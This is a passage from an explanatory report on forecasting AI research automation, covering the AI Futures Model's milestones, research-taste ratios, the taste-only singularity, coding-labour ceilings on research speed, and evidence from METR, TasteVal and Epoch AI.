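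METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after the maintainer's comments, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers were lenient in one respect, because METR told them to ignore missing tests, the fault it had found in every passing patch in 2025. It is unclear whether the two measures are improving at different rates. Maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but among record-setting models the difference is about 4 points a year and not statistically significant.

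Both studies bear on the specialisation gap too, because knowing a project's conventions is part of being a specialist. They are much less informative about large codebases because the patches were small. The 2025 study used large projects, at 100,000 and 8 million lines, but the human patches changed only a little over 500 lines on average. In the 2026 study the average was 17 lines. The forecasters' large-codebase milestone requires changes of more than 20,000 lines.

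## Milestones above the best human and the limits on what coding can add

An automated coder would still leave a company's researchers to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. The AI Futures Model treats this skill, research taste, separately from coding. To predict milestones beyond the automated coder, its forecasters had to estimate how far AI taste can rise above the best human's, and how much faster research can go when coding takes no time.

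### Measuring distance above the best human

AI Futures Project defines the later milestones relative to human ability. A superhuman AI researcher matches the research taste of the company's top human researcher and can also do all the coding. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds that top researcher by twice the gap between the top and median researchers. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) exceeds the best human at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.

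The meaning of "twice the gap" depends on whether the gap is a difference or a ratio. Suppose the median researcher's taste is worth 1 and the top researcher's is worth 3. As a difference, the gap is 2, so the superintelligent researcher, two gaps above the top, would be at 3 + 4 = 7. The forecasters use ratios, so each gap multiplies taste by 3, and the superintelligent researcher is at 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. In general, if r is the ratio of top to median, the milestone is r² times the top researcher's taste and r³ times the median's.

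| Top researcher relative to median | Superintelligent researcher relative to top | Superintelligent researcher relative to median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 3.7 | 14 | 51 |
| 5 | 25 | 125 |
| 6.25 | 39 | 244 |

Cubing the ratio also cubes any error in it. A ratio that is 10% too high puts the milestone 33% too high, and someone who estimates a ratio of 5 when the true ratio is 3 overstates the milestone by a factor of 4.6.

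The exact definition uses standard deviations. The forecasters imagine drawing endlessly many researchers from the process that produced the company's staff, as if from parallel Earths. They estimate the AI's percentile in that group and convert it into standard deviations above the median. The model puts the top researcher at the 99.9th percentile, or 3.1 standard deviations, so the superintelligent researcher is at 9.3. On a bell curve, about one person in 10²⁰ is that good. Far fewer people than that have ever lived, so the milestone extends a curve fitted to ordinary researchers and can't be checked against any human.

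Staff size matters here, as it does for the best programmer. If the top person were at the 99th percentile, as in a staff of about 100, the milestone would be about 19 times the median on the model's curve instead of 51. The forecasters avoid this problem for ASI by defining the median professional as the median person if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for the job.

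### How far ahead the best researcher is

The evidence for the human ratio is thin. For the April 2025 *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked friends who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. The median of eight answers was 6.25 times, higher than the forecasters' earlier guess of 4 times. They attributed a factor of 3.25 to choosing better experiments.

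The AI Futures Model uses a ratio of 3.7 for taste. By the cube rule, a ratio of 3.25 puts the superintelligent researcher at 34 times the median and 3.7 puts it at 51, so a modest revision to the ratio raised the milestone by about half. These ratios are based on opinions about colleagues, and they are even harder to check than estimates of how far good programmers are ahead of average ones, which at least used recorded working times.

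The model also assumes that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.5. A survey with 12 responses gives this assumption some support, since the gain per standard deviation was about the same near the top of the human range as over the whole upper half. No one knows whether the assumption still holds at 9.3 standard deviations.

The model also simplifies by averaging taste across the company's researchers, dropping people as AI surpasses them. In a real company, a few leaders choose directions for everyone else, so their taste probably counts for more than it does in the average.

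### Where the limits of intelligence come in

Taste presumably can't improve forever. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought an AI at the limits of intelligence would choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the top humans, because they saw no sharply diminishing returns at the top of the human range and no reason to think people are near the limit. That is a weaker basis than METR had for its RE-Bench ceilings, for which someone looked at each task.

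But the exact limit may not matter much. With a ratio of 3.7, the superintelligent researcher has about 14 times the top human's taste, and a limit of 1,000 times the top human's taste is still about 73 times higher than that. AI Futures Project ignores the limits when analysing whether progress speeds up, reasoning that they slow progress somewhat but usually have little effect on how long it takes to reach ASI.

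The forecasters' claim holds only if the limit is well above the milestone, as did the half-year claim about RE-Bench. If the best possible taste were 10 times the top human's, no AI could become a superintelligent researcher by this definition. A higher human ratio would also narrow the gap between the milestone and the limit. At a ratio of 10, the milestone is 100 times the top human, and at 32 it passes the 1,000-fold limit. Ratios that high look implausible, so the claim is reasonable if the 1,000-fold limit is roughly right.

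### How quickly AI taste improves

The forecasters estimated how quickly AI will pass through the human range of taste from how quickly it passed through the human range on a variety of other measures. The estimate matters because of a possible feedback loop they call a taste-only singularity. In this loop, better taste leads to better AI, which has better taste, and each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more computing power or better coding.

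Two numbers decide whether this happens. In the median case, each doubling of effective compute improves AI taste by a factor of 2^0.248, or about 19%. But ideas also get harder to find, and each doubling of software efficiency raises the research effort needed for further progress by a factor of 2^0.315, or about 24%. Taste doesn't quite keep up. Each doubling of research speed takes

2^(0.315 ÷ 0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

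times as long as the one before, so progress from taste alone gradually slows.

The human ratio also matters here, because the model raises AI taste by a certain number of standard deviations for each increase in effective compute, and a higher ratio makes each standard deviation worth more. With the other medians unchanged, a ratio of about 5.3 instead of 3.7 would balance the two effects, and anything higher would make progress accelerate. With the 3.25 from the 2025 survey, each doubling would take 33% longer. Whether the median case contains an explosion therefore depends on a difference that a dozen people could easily disagree about. The December 2025 simulations allowed for such uncertainty, and successive doublings got faster in 38% of them.

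Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, are more optimistic about acceleration. They assume that AI has automated AI research and that the computing power for experiments stays constant. In their model, software progress is at first 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They give about a 60% chance that it then accelerates, at least initially.

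The 60% and the 38% don't measure quite the same thing. Davidson and Houlden start mainly from how much less computing power AI has needed over time to reach the same performance, then adjust upward for improvements in ability. They express everything as an equivalent number of parallel workers. AI Futures Project considers taste a more natural measure, since a large crowd of mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one excellent researcher has. I expect both percentages to change a good deal with better data on AI taste.

 

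Such data have begun to appear. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight new research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while the same separate AI writes the code in every run. Each run gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts, about three per task, worked under the same conditions, and the best attempt on each task became the human baseline.

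Claude Opus 5.5 matched the baseline's results, and the baseline used 2.3 times as much computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the baseline was the best of three people, who is usually well short of the best of 1,000. On the AI Futures Model's curve, the top researcher's taste would be about 2.6 times that of the best of three typical colleagues. So if the experts resemble an AI company's staff, Opus 5.5 is roughly level with the top researcher on this narrow kind of work, give or take a factor of two.

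The advantage in computing time has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent trend into the AI Futures Model, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and there are good reasons to discount it:

- Final scores, ignoring computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Scores tend to rise more slowly late in a run, so a small lead in score can look like a large lead in time.
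- The tasks supply a quick, reliable score. On four tasks where the researchers withheld it, the advantage of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance.
- The benchmark leaves out choosing which problems to work on. Among 540 final submissions by AI models, none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either.

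### If coding were unlimited

Suppose a research project takes five weeks, two for coding and three for waiting while experiments run. If coding took no time, the project would still take three weeks, so faster coding could make research at most about 1.7 times as fast. In general, if coding takes up a share c of the time, the maximum speedup is 1 ÷ (1 − c).

The AI Futures Model has a parameter for this ceiling, the speed of research with infinite coding labour. Its 90% range is 2.0 to 201 times the present speed. In the simple calculation, a ceiling of 2.0 means that coding takes up half of research time, and a ceiling of 201 means that it takes up 99.5%. The high values make sense only if unlimited coding labour also changes which experiments people run and how they run them.

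Kokotajlo and Lifland listed some of these changes for a company whose coding goes about 100 times as fast. It could give all its chips to the most important project for a while, because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished (a speedup of 1.5 to 3 times). It could also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times), waste less computing power on bugs (1.2 to 2 times) and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5 times). Identical AI coders might share blind spots, which would reduce the gain by up to 20%. Together these gave a speedup of 5.8 times, and they settled on 5. A similar list for a superhuman AI researcher came to 417 times. They thought this was too high and used 25 instead, based on surveys. Multiplying many guessed gains together evidently tends to exaggerate the total.

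The AI Futures Model combines coding labour L and computing power for experiments C in the formula

X = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where X is the rate at which the company gets through experiments, α is the weight on computing power, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The median ρ is −0.155. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero as coding labour grows, and X levels off at α^(1/ρ) × C. The next table sets today's values of C and L to 1 and keeps C there. The middle column uses 20, the geometric midpoint of the range.

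| Coding labour | Speed if the ceiling is 2.0 | Speed if the ceiling is 20 | Speed if the ceiling is 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.07 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 100 times | 1.4 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 times | 1.6 | 6.1 | 19 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 20 | 201 |

Research speed approaches its ceiling very slowly as coders get faster. The two ends of the range differ by a factor of 100 when coding is unlimited, but only by a factor of 6 when coders are 100 times as fast. In the model, labour rises in proportion to coders' speed but only with roughly the square root of their number, so 100 times as many coders count as about 10 times the labour.

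The ceiling on coding matters most after the automated coder arrives. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that people alone would typically need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. If coding were 100 times as fast and research taste didn't change, this would take almost three years with a ceiling of 2.0 and about five and a half months with a ceiling of 201. In the AI Futures Model with Lifland's settings, the middle simulation takes about five years to go from the automated coder to ASI. A low ceiling on coding is one of several assumptions that can extend this beyond six and a half years. How quickly AI research taste improves has a larger effect, because taste multiplies the value of every experiment and the ceiling on coding doesn't limit it.

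AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also expected experiments to limit the pace of research. They guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast with abundant AI labour, but stressed their uncertainty. Their scenario included help with research directions and experimental design, so coding alone should add less. The upper part of the range from 2.0 to 201 therefore looks high.

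The ceiling could also fall over time. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the limited data suggest that software improvements can't sustain an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. Nobody has established whether they do. A method that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one, and if researchers have to test every idea near full size, even perfect coders will spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

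### A model without full automation or superhuman taste

Kwa's simpler model for METR makes different assumptions about both limits. It stops short of full automation and doesn't model research taste separately. It also assumes that people concentrate on whatever AI can't yet do, so when AI handles 99% of the tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour.

Research speed rises much less than that, because the model raises labour to a power of roughly 0.1 to 0.35. Full use of the 99% makes research about 1.6 to 5 times as fast for a given amount of computing power. This is close to what the AI Futures Model gives for 100-fold coding labour, although Kwa's formula has no ceiling. He argues that the choice of formula matters little, since the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he models, except in the fastest simulations.

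Even so, most of his simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, with growth in computing power contributing more than growth in labour. A low ceiling on coding therefore mainly rules out a sudden jump soon after coding is automated. AI progress could still be fast if companies keep buying chips.

Kwa's model makes software efficiency progressively harder to improve but omits a maximum. In most simulations, efficiency rises between 1,000-fold and 10 million-fold by 2035. If the best possible software were only 1,000 times as efficient as today's, nearly all of those simulations would exceed the limit. Kwa presents the model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of what happens afterwards, when such a limit would matter most.

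### How far coding gains have carried through

Engineers at the leading companies are producing more code. Epoch AI examined 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public repository for Codex, its coding tool. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each accepted change, then added up the hours for each person's working day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of those days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2.0% a year earlier and 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025.

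The total was under 12 hours on three-quarters of the days. The estimates are rough, since the highest of the three was typically 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the hours as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have skipped some of this work or built something simpler.

METR (2026) similarly distinguishes speed from value in a May survey of AI use. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, but the gain in value is small if the dashboard isn't important to the project. Respondents' median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Such self-reports may well be too high, especially if people think of speed when asked about value.

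The AI Futures formula gives an estimate of how much a coding gain might speed up research. Anthropic's employees put their uplift at about 4. If that means the work of four times as many coders, it counts as twice the labour in the formula, and research goes 1.07 to 1.5 times as fast, depending on the ceiling. METR later estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, which is above that range. If METR's estimate is right, either coding helps research more than the formula allows, or AI has started to contribute in other ways, such as choosing experiments. But the estimate is uncertain enough that the formula could still be right.

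In 2025, forecasters considered a larger speedup unlikely. In a pilot survey that METR (2025) describes, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. A twofold acceleration at one company makes 8% look low, though it doesn't settle the question.

AI systems also fall short on ordinary professional work. In a November test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on tasks its own staff do. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index.
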